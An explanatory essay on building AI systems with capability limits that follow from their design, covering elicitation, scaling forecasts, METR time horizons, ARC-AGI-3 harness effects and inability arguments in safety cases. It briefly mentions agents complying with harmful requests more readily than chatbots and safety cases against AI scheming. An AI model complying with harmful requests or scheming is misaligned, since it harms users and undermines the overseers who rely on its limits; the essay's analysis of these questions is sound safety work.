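# Designing AI Systems Whose Capabilities Are Predictable by Construction

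## What it means to predict a capability from a system's design

An AI system's capabilities are predictable by construction when its designers can derive from its design, before they run it, what it will be unable to do. Developers of general models, which are trained on broad data and used for many tasks, mostly train a model first and then test it to find out what it can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, such models sometimes develop new capabilities unpredictably, and test results before release are an unreliable guide to their performance in real use.

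The alternative is to look for structural limits, which are upper bounds on capability that follow from a system's construction rather than from tests. Such a limit might come from the training data, the amount of computation, the available tools or how the parts fit together.

The running example is a translation service whose owner wants to be able to say that it translates documents and does nothing else. If the service runs on a general model, it also contains whatever else that model learned, such as programming, chemistry or how to write persuasive letters. The owner can't assess these other capabilities from the quality of the translations.

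### How a language model works, and how it becomes an agent

The most familiar general model is the large language model. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model is a neural network, a long series of multiplications, additions and simple functions with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software then picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. Each run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass.

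In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network an enormous quantity of text and adjust the weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that really came next. Nobody specifies which skills the network should acquire. Grammar, arithmetic and a knowledge of chemistry all help to guess the next token of some text, so training can produce all of them. In post-training, developers refine the result with chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, outputs that a computer can check.

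Many models now write a chain of thought, or intermediate working, before they answer. Each token takes another forward pass, so a longer chain means more computation on the same question. The chain also lets the network's earlier layers use results from its later ones, which can't happen within a single pass. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that in the standard design, the written text is the only route by which those results can get back. The same weights can therefore solve harder problems when the model has room to write, so a definite prediction of what a model can do has to specify how much it may write.

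A language model on its own only produces tokens. To make it act, developers add a scaffold, which is ordinary software that feeds the model inputs, calls tools and strings its outputs together. For example, when the model writes a request for a web search in an agreed format, the scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the model's input and runs the model again. Repeating this loop many times, with a goal in the instructions, produces an agent, which is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. The model is only one part of this system, so a limit that holds for the model alone may not hold for the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the distinction with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

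### Capability, tendency and affordance

Capability, as this subject needs the word, is what a system can do when someone tries competently to get it to do it. The trying has a name of its own, elicitation, and covers prompting, tools, extra computation and further training. One way to write the definition down is to let $E$ be the set of elicitation methods within some budget, and $q_e(s,T)$ the probability that system $s$ completes task $T$ under method $e$. Then

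$$C(s,T) = \max_{e \in E} q_e(s,T).$$

The budget matters because with unlimited further training someone could turn the model into a different one, and no upper bound on its capability would hold. A claim about capability is therefore incomplete without a description of what $E$ contains.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats a capability as a hidden property of the system that explains success across tasks, and more of it never makes success less likely. There is no agreed scale for capabilities. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability, notes that a score is average performance under one theory and an estimate of mastery of a list of skills under another, and that the two scores are not directly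 comparable.

A tendency, or propensity, is what a system is inclined to do. Risk aversion is an example, and its best level depends on the task, since some tasks call for caution and others for boldness. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes how to place a model on scales for such traits, partly by deliberately moving it from −3 to +3 through changes to its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives. A trait that a paragraph of instructions can move that far cannot serve as a limit on what the system can do. The software around a model also affects its tendencies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same models do as chatbots.

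A translation service that declines to write malicious code has shown a tendency, but its owner still doesn't know whether a more skilful request would succeed. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* criticises existing tests for confusing tendency with capability, since a refusal and an inability can get the same score.

An affordance is an action open to a system through its tools, permissions and connections. A translation service with no network connection cannot send an email, even if its model can write one well. European rules for the most advanced models make similar distinctions. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice Key Takeaways*, a law firm's summary, gives offensive cyber skills as an example of a capability and lawlessness as an example of a propensity. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, a developer may use a change in affordances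 or in computation at the time of use as a trigger for new tests. The developer should also consider the surrounding software when assessing risk.

### Three kinds of prediction

Predicting what a system can do may mean predicting that it will succeed at a task, that it will fail, or that it will reach a certain score, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

A lower bound, $C(s,T) \ge a$, is a claim that the system will manage the task. One elicitation method that works is enough to establish it, but reliability remains a difficulty. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with an invented model that gets four attempts at each of ten tasks. If the model solves nine tasks on every attempt and the tenth on none, its floor (tasks solved every time) and its ceiling (tasks solved at least once) are both 90%. If it solves each of those nine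 on only some attempts, the ceiling stays at 90% and the floor falls to zero. The floor matters to a customer who depends on the translation service, while the ceiling matters to someone worried about misuse.

An upper bound, $C(s,T) \le b$, means that the system will not manage the task, or will do so with at most some small probability. Testing supports such a bound poorly because it applies to every method in $E$, including methods nobody has thought of yet. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how training changes reasoning, treats a task as effectively impossible for a model after 128 attempts without a success. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of 128 straight failures is $(1-p)^{128}$, which stays above 5% until $p$ passes about 2.3%. At that rate, someone who can recognise a right answer and makes a hundred independent attempts has about a 90% chance of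 getting at least one. The calculation also covers only the prompt and settings that the testers used. A structural limit is an upper bound derived from the construction of the system, so it covers untried methods as well as tried ones.

A point forecast is an estimate of how well the system will score. It concerns $q_e$ for one particular $e$, the test conditions, so it can be very accurate without bounding anything. Scaling laws, which relate a model's average error to its size, data and computation, yield point forecasts. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes another source, ability profiles, which rate a model on 18 dimensions and are used to predict its success on unseen tasks.

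### A formal definition of predictability

*Predictable artificial intelligence* by Zhou, Casares and colleagues, published as a journal article in 2026, is the fullest attempt to define AI predictability. It defines the term as the extent to which people can anticipate "key validity indicators of present and future AI ecosystems". A validity indicator is a measurable outcome such as correctness or safety. In the simple case, an ecosystem is a distribution $\mathcal{E}$ over combinations of a task instance $i$, a system $s$ and a user $u$.

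They then measure unpredictability by the error of the best available forecaster:

$$Q = \min_{f \in F} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ S\big(f(i,s,u),\, v\big) \right].$$

Here $f$ is a forecaster that receives the task, the system and the user and returns probabilities for the validity indicator $V$, whose actual value is $v$. $F$ is the family of forecasters that someone can build and run within a given budget. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the combinations in $\mathcal{E}$ and over chance in the outcomes. The function $S$ penalises bad forecasts, and its expected penalty is lowest when the forecast matches the true probability. One such function is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome.

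Six imaginary self-driving cars illustrate what the formula measures. Each completes 62.5% of its journeys. The first fails on winding roads, so a forecaster who knows only how winding the road is can predict fairly well which journeys will fail, and $Q$ is low. Another's failures depend on both bends and fog, so the forecaster needs to know both. The last two cars' failures follow no simple pattern in bends or fog. A passenger would be much better off with the first car, even though all six have the same average performance. Some error may also be irreducible. If an event is truly random with probability 0.7, even a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.21.

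Predictability depends on the forecaster as well as on the system. The earlier preprint, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), points out that some phenomena look unpredictable until a new method or more effort finds the pattern. So a system may seem unpredictable only because nobody has yet built a good enough forecaster.

This definition is not enough for someone who wants limits by design. It accepts a forecast from any source, so a statistical forecaster trained on past test results counts as much as a proof. It also averages over a given distribution of tasks and users. Let $V=1$ mean that the translation service has produced working malicious code, and suppose this happens once in 10,000 requests. A forecaster that always answers "never" has an expected Brier score of 0.0001, which is nearly perfect, but it misses every case that an upper bound is meant to rule out. If users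 then learn a better way to ask for such code, $\mathcal{E}$ changes and that score no longer applies.

A system can have a low $Q$ and still perform badly. Zhou and colleagues note that a classifier that always gives the wrong answer is perfectly predictable, and they recommend weighing predictability against performance. They list how much predictability is enough among the open questions.

They also warn against assuming that simple systems are predictable in their sense. If a program sends every customer complaint to department four, anyone can foresee its next output, but foreseeing which complaints it will send to the wrong place requires knowing the right department for each one, which was the original problem. This is a fair objection to the idea that simplicity is enough, but it is weaker against structural limits. One can be certain, without reading a single complaint, that the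 program will never send anything to department two. Setting an upper bound requires knowing where success is impossible, which is often much easier than knowing where it will occur.

### Measuring an ability and deducing a limit

A pocket calculator's capabilities are easy to predict from its design. Its circuits carry out a few arithmetic operations, and its display shows perhaps eight digits. Anyone can deduce from these two facts that it cannot translate a contract, whichever buttons the user presses. Anyone can also predict its individual outputs by doing the same arithmetic on paper.

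A programmer can predict how well a chess engine will play without being able to predict every move. Strong engines beat the people who wrote them. A programmer who could foresee each of the engine's moves without running it could play those moves and be as strong as the engine, so a programmer who loses to the engine cannot foresee them all. The programmer can still make a point forecast of the result by measuring the engine's past performance. Under the Elo system, which rates players from their past games, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent has an expected score of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$, or about 0.91 for a lead of 400 points.

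A chess engine's design determines what it can do at all. A conventional engine receives a position, searches through continuations and returns one legal move, out of perhaps thirty or forty in a typical position. People can't predict which move an engine stronger than they are will choose, but neither its strength nor the depth of its search expands the range of possible outputs. Zhou and colleagues similarly separate behaviour from outcome for self-driving cars: nobody can foresee every action on a journey, partly because other drivers are unpredictable, but the passenger needs to know only whether the car will arrive safely.

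The same reasoning is of little use for a general language model. Its output is text, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{5000}$ possible answers a thousand tokens long. These include a faultless translation, a working computer virus and a proof of an open conjecture, and the output format rules out none of them. The weights the model learned in training determine which of these it can produce. Nobody can yet interpret those weights well enough to list the model's skills, so developers measure its capabilities instead.

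Researchers can deduce some limits on a model's computation from its architecture, without querying the model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did this for Google's Gemma 3 models, calculating upper bounds on opaque serial depth, the longest sequence of dependent operations that a system can carry out between two points that people can read. For the largest of the four models, the bound is 11,662 operations at the maximum input length. This bound limits a kind of computation, and showing that the model cannot do a particular task takes further argument.

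Designers can set such limits in four main ways. They can build a specialist, a system trained or cut down to do one kind of task. They can bound the computation the system performs in each step. They can restrict its tools, and with them its affordances. Or they can divide the system into components, which are built and tested separately and have defined inputs and outputs. Two proposals extend these ideas to a whole system. Comprehensive AI services would supply general abilities through many services, each with its own task, instead of through a single general agent. Scientist AI would be a predictor, a system that only estimates how likely statements are to be true.

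## How well the capabilities of general models can be forecast from measurements

Designers who limit a system give up some of what a general model can do. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well developers can forecast the capabilities of a general model without such limits, using measurements of that model or of smaller ones. They can forecast the training loss, the quantity that pre-training reduces, very well. Using the loss to forecast what the model will be able to do is much harder.

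### From training loss to task scores

Kaplan and colleagues published an influential set of scaling laws for the loss in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues followed in 2022 with the form

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $L$ is the average loss per token, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, since nobody can fully predict text. Developers train a series of small models, fit the five constants to the results and calculate the loss of a much larger model before they pay to train it. Hoffmann and colleagues put $\alpha$ at about 0.34, so ten times as many weights shrink the second term to a little under half its size.

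The loss averages over every token in a large sample of text, but a test score depends on only a few of them. A model can therefore lower its loss by getting better at predicting recipes and football reports without improving at chemistry.

Many tests also give credit only for a fully correct answer. Suppose an answer needs 50 correct tokens and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability $p^{50}$.

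| Accuracy per token | Average number of correct tokens | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 0.001% |
| 90% | 45 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 61% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 90% to 95% multiplies the success rate by about 15. At 90%, a test of 100 such questions has a 60% chance of producing no correct answers, so the testers would probably record a zero and see no sign of the coming increase.

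### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues called abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack "emergent abilities". On some tasks, every model below a certain size scored about as well as random guessing, and larger models did much better. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted these jumps by extrapolating from the smaller models.

In their 2023 reply, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the scoring produced many of the jumps. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers to arithmetic problems, the sudden improvement became gradual. The table above shows a similar difference between the middle column, which rises gradually, and the last column, which rises suddenly.

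Changing the score doesn't always remove sudden jumps in performance. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work in which some breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent". Other researchers found inverse scaling, where larger models do worse.

Schaeffer and colleagues explain many jumps well, but their explanation is of limited use for forecasting. Someone worried about malicious code wants to know when a model will write a program that works, and a program with 45 correct tokens out of 50 usually doesn't. Partial-credit scores can give early warning if someone is already measuring the right quantity on the right task and knows roughly how many steps have to go right, so they can't warn of a capability that nobody has thought to test.

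### Particular tasks and averages

How common are smooth trends? Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. They checked whether the score $y$ on each task followed the curve

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b,$$

where $x$ measures the model's error on text held out of training and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants fitted to the data. A good fit lets a forecaster extend the curve to larger models. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly in this way. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too noisily or showed no trend.

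The trends also depended on seemingly minor choices. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when the held-out text came from C4. When Lourie and colleagues used programming languages as the held-out text, the order reversed. They also compared two research groups' results on ten shared tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, one group's scores rose and fell as scale increased, while the other's followed a clean trend. The groups' setups differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

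This evidence has limits. The 39% is the share of tasks with a smooth trend, not the share of forecasts that would turn out right. One of the two groups used models with at most a billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. Lourie and colleagues think better methods may overcome some of the difficulties with forecasting. Still, their results mean a developer can't assume a smooth trend for a new task and has to check for one.

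Average scores over many tasks are easier to forecast than scores on individual tasks. David Owen extrapolated both across a tenfold increase in training computation in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). The average error was about 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, and about 18 points for individual tasks.

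Some of this difference is simple statistics. If the forecast for each of $n$ tasks has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, then the error of the average has standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

If forecast errors on 25 tasks each have a standard deviation of $\sigma = 20$ points, the forecast of the average is typically off by about 4 points if the errors are independent, and by about 7 if their correlation is 0.1. Forecasts that are too high on some tasks cancel forecasts that are too low on others, so a good forecast of an average can hide large mistakes about particular abilities, including dangerous ones.

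Owen's result is evidence against the assumption that a narrow system is a predictable one. The owner of the translation service may find it harder to forecast the service's score on Finnish contracts than to forecast a general model's average score across hundreds of tests. The result isn't evidence against firm limits on what a system can do, since the owner could be badly wrong about Finnish contracts and still be right that the service can't write a computer program.

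### Predicting success on a single question

An average score poorly predicts whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems. That figure doesn't distinguish the easiest problem in the set from the hardest, and it extrapolates poorly to other mathematics tests.

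ADeLe, a method developed by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, describes questions and models on the same scales. A language model follows written rubrics to rate how much each question demands on 18 dimensions, from 0 upwards. Eleven of these are broad abilities such as logical reasoning, and five are areas of knowledge. The last two are how unusual the question is and how much work it contains. The amount of work is rated separately because ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one, even though they need no more mathematical ability. The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, then tested 15 language models on them to estimate each model's level on every dimension.

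In a simplified example with four dimensions, a model has abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question has demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The method predicts failure because the second demand exceeds the second ability. In practice, a small statistical model called an assessor learns from past results how to turn the demands into a probability of success. Assessors predicted success better than either a method based on numerical summaries of the question's text or a fine-tuned language model. Their advantage was largest on tasks and benchmarks that were not in their training data.

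ADeLe is an improvement for someone deciding whether to trust an existing model with a particular question. It is less help to developers planning a new model, because they have to build the model and run it on the questions before they can estimate its abilities. The questions are also all text, so an ability profile doesn't cover long jobs in which an agent uses tools and recovers from its mistakes.

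### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures agents on longer tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to do the tasks and records how long they take. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The measure doesn't include the agent's own working time, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

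METR normally runs an agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. If $t$ is the human time and $h$ the 50% horizon, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{k}},$$

where $k$ sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. With $k=1$, the horizon for 80% success is a quarter of the horizon for 50%.

The horizon is also an average. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A user therefore can't predict which of these tasks it will complete just from how long they take people.

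Time horizons have grown steadily enough to encourage forecasts. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. At the long-run rate, that increase would have taken roughly eight months. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already considered the January forecast much too conservative.

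The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those completion times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The horizons of recent models also fell by up to 20% when METR corrected a modelling mistake in March (METR, 2026).

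Equal steps on the time-horizon scale aren't equally difficult either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

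*How to game the METR plot* raises a more basic objection, that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve. This is partly right. If the tasks are spread evenly over the logarithm of their length, a model that solves a fixed extra share of them multiplies its horizon by a fixed factor. But the curve doesn't explain why new models keep solving more tasks at such a regular pace. That regularity comes from the models themselves, and it makes the trend useful for forecasting.

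### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the test setup

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games, but frontier models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026.

Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness (scaffold). According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. A forecaster in March could not have extrapolated this from the scores, because every model was near zero and there was no trend to extend. Even the previous OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%, according to Raschka (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

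The 62.7% score was a poor guide to what the same model could do. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a provider adapter, a setup suited to the developer's own software. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. ARC Prize ran both setups at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works on a problem.

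| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising effort from medium to maximum adds 24 points on the standard harness but almost nothing with the adapter, because with the adapter the model is already close to a perfect score at medium effort. So a tester could not have used the effect of effort measured on one setup to predict its effect on the other. The best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best run on the standard harness.

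Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 depended on both the model and its harness, although Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness alone. OpenAI had already tried the harness's two changes on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the changes tripled that model's scores, but tripling a score of 7.8% still leaves it below 25%. The harness would therefore not have brought the older model close to Astra's score.

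The gap was still there in November. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard harness, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 100% with a provider adapter. A common harness makes it fairer to compare models from different companies, although Raschka points out that developers usually train a model with one main harness in mind, so a shared one may understate its performance. The higher score is the relevant one for judging capability.

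In one of the games, no frontier model had got past the first level on the official harness by July. With OpenAI's two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels without any new training. Treating the official result as an upper limit would therefore have underestimated a model that already existed. Any serious test of a claimed limit includes a deliberate search for such settings.

### Upper limits

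METR can put an upper bound on a model's ability only if its tests include tasks that the model can't do. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made this difficult. METR's 95% confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from about 5 hours to 66 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

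METR responded with harder tests. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented new evidence on public models and concluded that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The new suite adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on some capabilities was still exponential, but when models designed evaluations themselves, METR's staff judged none of them useful.

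METR also gave its conclusions about Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the strongest models now available, partly in words. After testing the model before release, METR (2026) called it a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. METR wrote that it was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, but thought this unlikely. This informed opinion may well be correct, but it is not based on a measured upper limit.

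Forecasts from benchmarks can also be too high. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR cautions that agents do worse on messier work, so some gap is to be expected.

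This kind of error is no reassurance to someone who needs an upper limit on a model's capabilities, because poor results in ordinary use don't show how well the model can do in other conditions. A model may do badly at a company's everyday work because it lacks context that the staff have, but do very well for a person who supplies that context or picks a task with a checkable answer.

Measurements already predict the average scores of general models fairly well, at least for models not much larger than those already tested, so a constrained design has little to gain by making those scores more predictable. It has to do better at setting upper bounds on what a model can do. For a general model, developers' only evidence for such a bound is usually that their attempts to elicit the capability failed.

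## Stating a limit on capability and testing whether it holds

Even if every attempt to elicit a capability fails, the developer doesn't know whether an untried one would succeed. To claim a firmer limit, the developer has to explain why every attempt of a certain kind would fail, then look for a case where the explanation doesn't hold. This takes five steps.

1. Name the capability as an outcome that people can check. "Writes a program that erases a test computer's files when someone runs it" will do. "Is dangerous" won't, because two people could watch the same test and disagree about the result. The designer also states the highest success rate that the claim allows, which may be zero.
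2. Fix the conditions. These are the tools the system has, the computation and the number of attempts it gets, whether anyone may train it further, and which other systems it may work with. Together they determine the set $E$ of elicitation methods that the limit covers.
3. Name the design feature that supports the limit, and explain how it leads to failure. "The system has no network connection, so it can't send a message" is an explanation of this kind.
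4. List the assumptions, including the dull ones. The limit may depend on the weights staying secret, on accurate records of the training data or on the surrounding software having no serious bugs.
5. Try to break the limit. Testers may use anything that the conditions allow, and they attack the assumptions as well as the claim. If they succeed, the designer has to change the design or make a smaller claim. Blocking the one prompt that worked isn't enough, because the explanation was wrong and other prompts will probably work too.

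The usefulness of a claimed limit depends largely on the conditions it covers. A limit that covers only polite requests in English is nearly useless. No limit holds under unlimited further training, so the claim needs a training budget. A reasonable budget is well below the cost of building the forbidden capability from scratch, since anyone who can afford to build it doesn't need this system. If users may combine the system with a general model, the claim has to be about what the system adds, because the general model may already have the capability.

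### Drexler's argument from boundaries

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which proposes supplying AI as many separate services, gives a reason to expect that a design feature can rule out a capability even in a neural network nobody can interpret. Developers may not understand how a network represents what it knows, but they control what goes into it, what they train it to do and how much computation it may use. Drexler draws several conclusions from this, some much better supported than others.

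One is that a system can't use information that it never received, either in training or in use. This is close to a logical truth. Information theory has a matching theorem, the data processing inequality. Let $X$ be some fact, $Z$ everything that enters the system and $Y$ its output. If $X$ can influence $Y$ only through $Z$, then

$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how far knowing one quantity helps to predict another. If the inputs are no help in predicting a random 20-digit password, the output is no help either. The system's chance of naming the password in one guess is $10^{-20}$, however intelligent it is.

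The theorem is much more useful for passwords, private records and other arbitrary facts than for skills and other things that a system could work out. Drexler accepts that inference makes the boundary of a system's knowledge less clear, but only within limits, since nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that contained no language. The best move in a chess position, however, follows from the rules, so a system that has the rules lacks only the computation needed to find it. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. In the same way, deleting every document about a poison from the training data won't keep the recipe out if the remaining chemistry is enough to derive it.

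For skills, Drexler makes a different claim, that abilities far from a system's task will be "reliably absent", such as theorem proving in a vision system or vehicle guidance in a translation system. This is an empirical prediction, and Drexler offers no way to measure the distance between two abilities. Ordinary web text contains plenty of both programming and translation, though the two may seem far apart. Drexler also observes that broad knowledge of the world can improve translation, and that translation systems already train on open-ended collections of text. So a developer who wants better translations has a reason to add training material that also teaches other skills. Only tests on narrowly trained models can show how often the distant abilities are absent.

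Drexler's reason for making the bet is that extra abilities use up model capacity, training time and computation. A race car can't transport a load of passengers, and a developer who penalises waste should likewise end up with a translation system that can't plan a route. Suppose training minimises the error on the task plus $\lambda$ times the cost of the network. An ability that costs $c$ and reduces the error by $b$ is then worth keeping only if

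$$b > \lambda c.$$

For an ability with no bearing on the task, $b$ is zero, so the best network leaves it out.

This can go wrong in several ways. The developer may set $\lambda$ too low. The ability may help slightly with the task, or add almost no computation because it reuses machinery the task needs anyway. Training also finds a good network rather than the best possible one, so some useless abilities may survive. Drexler suggests choosing the penalty to shape the system instead of copying the market price of computation, but this deals only with the first problem. Today's general language models translate, program and plan routes with the same weights. Nobody optimised them for translation alone, so they don't refute Drexler, but they show that one network can hold seemingly unrelated abilities with little extra computation.

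Drexler similarly expects that a system with access to an efficient outside resource during training, such as a calculator, won't develop the same ability internally. People could then see when the system calculates by watching its calls to the calculator. This expectation depends on the same pressure to save resources, so it can fail for the same reasons.

### A weather model and a translation service

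Suppose the owners of two systems both want to claim that their system can't write malicious code. One is a weather model, a neural network trained only on past weather records. It takes a grid of atmospheric measurements and returns a grid of numbers for the next day. The other is the translation service, which runs on a general language model.

| Step | Weather model | Translation service |
|---|---|---|
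| Capability | Producing a malicious program that works | Producing a malicious program that works and wasn't already in the document |
| Conditions | Any input grid, no further training | Any document, any number of attempts, no further training |
| Design feature | Only weather records go in, and only numbers come out | None that bears on the claim |
| Main assumption | Other software treats the output only as weather | The model refuses or fails every time |
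| Obvious attack | Hide text or code in the training records | Word the request as a translation job |

The weather model's output format doesn't rule out harmful output by itself. A grid with a million points and 16 bits at each point holds 2 megabytes, which is enough for a long novel or a computer virus, so some grid of temperatures would be a malicious program if a computer ran it as code. The limit is strong because an attacker would have to get around two barriers: the software that receives the grid draws a map from it instead of running it, and the network was never trained on text or code.

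The weather model can still do harm, even though its owner has ruled out one capability. A crew that relies on a wrong forecast can lose its ship in a storm, and someone can use an accurate forecast to choose the day to release a toxic gas. The owner would need separate arguments about these risks.

The translation service's owner has trouble defining the capability they want to limit. A faithful translation of a manual that contains malicious code will contain the same code, so the claim can only be about what the service adds. That is also hard to define, because a user could describe in French what each line of a program should do and ask for a translation into Python, which is partly translation and partly programming. The design doesn't prevent this, since text can contain code and the general model has learned to write it. The owner can only point out that the model usually refuses,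 which is a tendency rather than a limit on its capability.

If the service keeps no records between jobs and nobody trains it on customers' documents, the owner also knows that it can't disclose one customer's unpublished contract to another. The service doesn't have the first customer's contract when it works for the second, so the wording of the request makes no difference.

### Inability arguments in safety cases

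Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Researchers have adapted the method to AI. In an AI safety case, an inability argument is the claim that the system is incapable of causing the harm in question, even if it tries.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sets out the standard structure for arguing that a limit on capability holds. A red team, acting as attackers, lists ways in which users or the AI could cause an unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted the system. It then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that an AI that fails them couldn't carry out those plans either. Developers show that the AI fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning (further training) on them. They also have to assume that fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability and that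 the AI won't gain it while in use. The red team has to be about as good at thinking of dangerous plans as the users and the AI are, which becomes harder to believe as models improve.

In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) wrote that developers were relying mainly on such arguments to suggest that current systems couldn't cause a catastrophe. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies the approach to cyber attacks. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) sketch a case in which developers divide the claim into several capability "red lines" and give evidence that the system crosses none of them. They add that they don't claim such a case would be sound, even for near-term systems.

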